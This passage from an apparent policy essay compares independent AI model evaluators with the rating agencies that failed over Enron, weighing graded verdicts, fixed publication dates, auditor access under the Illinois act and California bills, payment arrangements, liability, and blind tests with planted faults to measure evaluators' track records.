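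The evaluator could soften its verdict without consciously lying. If it cut its estimate of the risk from 20% to 5%, the expected damage would fall to $500 million, less than the cost of waiting, and "adequate" would seem the right verdict. Three weeks of tests on a new model may not be enough to tell which figure is more accurate. The developer, its investors and its waiting customers would have reasons to argue for 5%, while the people at risk from the attack would not know that the estimate was in question.

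If the evaluator published a damaging verdict and lost $3 million, it would survive as long as its other clients stayed. The greater danger is that other developers would see what happened and stop giving it access to unreleased models. With large reserves, such as METR's, it could pay its staff for a few years, but it could not replace that access.

### Where the comparison with Enron fails

The contracts in the hypothetical are invented, and most evaluations today have no automatic consequences. In its 2026 reports, METR disagreed with Anthropic on important points, but this triggered no known contract clause. Evaluators therefore have more freedom now than the rating agencies had in November 2001, but less power to make a developer change course.

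A developer can also recover from a delay more easily than Enron could recover from a junk rating. It can keep selling its older models and release the new one after testing. Anthropic lost public access to two models in June 2026 and was still agreeing on deadlines with the White House in December. A smaller company that had borrowed heavily to train one model would be more vulnerable.

A junk rating could make a company more likely to default, but an evaluator's verdict does not make a model more dangerous. A warning can even reduce the risk if the developer then fixes the flaw. The main exception is a report detailed enough for attackers to use in exploiting the flaw.

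These differences make a damaging verdict easier to justify, and so does the difference in who would be hurt by a mistaken approval. Enron's bondholders had chosen to lend to it, and most were institutions with their own analysts. The Illinois act concerns incidents in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and the victims could be people who had no dealings with the developer. They could not have protected themselves by reading the evaluator's report or selling a bond. Waiting for certainty is therefore harder to defend in an AI evaluator than in a rating agency.

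### Grades and publication dates

An evaluator could reduce the temptation to soften a verdict by grading models on a scale instead of passing or failing them, but only if the consequences were gradual too. The temptation is strongest near a line that separates normal business from disaster, as BBB- did for Enron. The rating agencies already had about twenty grades, but laws and contracts had singled out one step on that scale. In the hypothetical, a doubtful result could limit the customers to low-risk uses for a month instead of suspending their contracts. This would make contracts harder to write, and many buyers would probably still prefer a simple yes or no.

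On 8 November, Moody's was ready to announce a downgrade but held it back while Enron's banks argued. If the evaluator had to publish on a date announced before testing began, readers would notice any such delay. Illinois goes part of the way by requiring a developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But the 30 days begin only when the report arrives, so a developer could still spend months disputing drafts.

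A fixed publication date can also lead to hasty conclusions or reveal a flaw before the developer has repaired it. The evaluator could limit both problems by publishing its verdict on time, stating which work is unfinished, and releasing the technical details later. A similar approach would have suited Moody's, which could have announced on 8 November that Enron was investment grade only if the merger went through on better terms.

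### Refusing to give a verdict

The agencies never threatened to withdraw Enron's rating when it refused to give them its trading results. An AI evaluator could list the information it needs before it starts, and publicly refuse to give a verdict if the developer withholds any of it. The threat is more credible if it comes before anyone knows the answer, because the refusal then follows a rule and doesn't look like an accusation.

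Refusing to give a verdict does little harm only if nothing important depends on it. Lieberman thought withdrawing Enron's rating would probably have put the company out of business, and a missing verdict would stop the contracts in the hypothetical just as a bad one would. Refusing could also penalize a developer for keeping a secret from rivals or attackers, such as how a model could help with a biological weapon.

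Developers also have less public-spirited reasons for secrecy, such as the fear of lawsuits that Cooley describes. Access rules can separate these from the public-spirited reasons better than a developer's promise can. The Illinois act entitles auditors to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer may require auditors to read the materials on its premises, forbid copying and restrict their notes. These rules keep secrets from rivals but not from auditors, though they make errors harder for anyone else to catch.

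It would help if a government office received the unredacted report, because officials who see only what the public sees cannot check whether the redactions were justified. The two law firms describe Illinois's rule differently. Latham & Watkins write that the state receives a redacted copy, while Cooley mentions only "the audit report".

An auditor who finds an urgent danger may also be unable to warn anyone. A July 2025 version of AB 1405, summarised for the California Assembly, would have let auditors disclose a client's confidential information only with written permission or in listed cases, such as a subpoena or an official inquiry. The evaluator in the hypothetical might then have had to wait for a regulator to ask about the danger. The bill does include a useful safeguard, described by CalMatters, that forbids auditors from retaliating against their own employees for certain kinds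 of whistleblowing. An exception for imminent danger could be limited to warning officials, since a broader one would make developers more cautious about sharing information.

### Payment, liability and track records

California and Illinois both let developers pay their auditors, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rules out the worst arrangement from the mortgage years, but the developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to rehire it. A common fund would remove both powers. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their revenue, and a public body could assign each one an evaluator. Illinois already plans to charge large developers this way to cover the cost of administering its act.

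Assignment also has drawbacks. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to have both the technical skill and the independence that Illinois requires, so the assigning body would often have little choice. A developer would have to open its records to evaluators it had not selected, and evaluators would gain less from doing good work. Assignment would also address only a minor cause of the rating agencies' failure with Enron, since Enron's fees hardly mattered to them. Nor would it secure access by itself, since even METR, which takes no money from developers, depends on their cooperation.

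Legal liability, which the rating agencies largely escaped after Enron, could discourage evaluators from softening their verdicts. If evaluators had to pay damages for careless approvals, "adequate" would no longer be the safe choice in the hypothetical. But if developers could also sue over mistaken warnings, an evaluator with an income of $15 million could face a claim for $1 billion in lost revenue. Few evaluators could take that risk, and those that did might write reports too vague to sue over.

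A rule narrower than full liability for negligence would protect warnings given in good faith and make evaluators liable only for approvals they knew were false or gave recklessly. It could apply to an evaluator whose private messages contradicted its report, as the emails of Merrill's internet analysts did. It would not cover ordinary carelessness, which the Senate staff saw as the rating agencies' main fault. But it would probably do less damage to a small field than full liability, which could push evaluators to fail every doubtful model.

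Published track records would let readers compare evaluators, but they can mislead. Like a rating agency that trusts every company's accounts, an evaluator that approved every model would have a good record as long as disasters were rare. California's designated bodies will have to report each year on their methods and changes in their funding, but SB 813 does not require them to list past verdicts that proved wrong.

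Tests with known answers would give evaluators a better record. Someone could hide faults in some models, leave others alone, and give them all to evaluators who did not know which was which. The results would show how many faults each evaluator found and how often it raised a false alarm. Building realistic faults would be expensive, and accidental faults might be harder to find than planted ones. But an evaluator that had found 18 of 20 hidden faults, with few false alarms, could cite that result when a developer called its warning mistaken.
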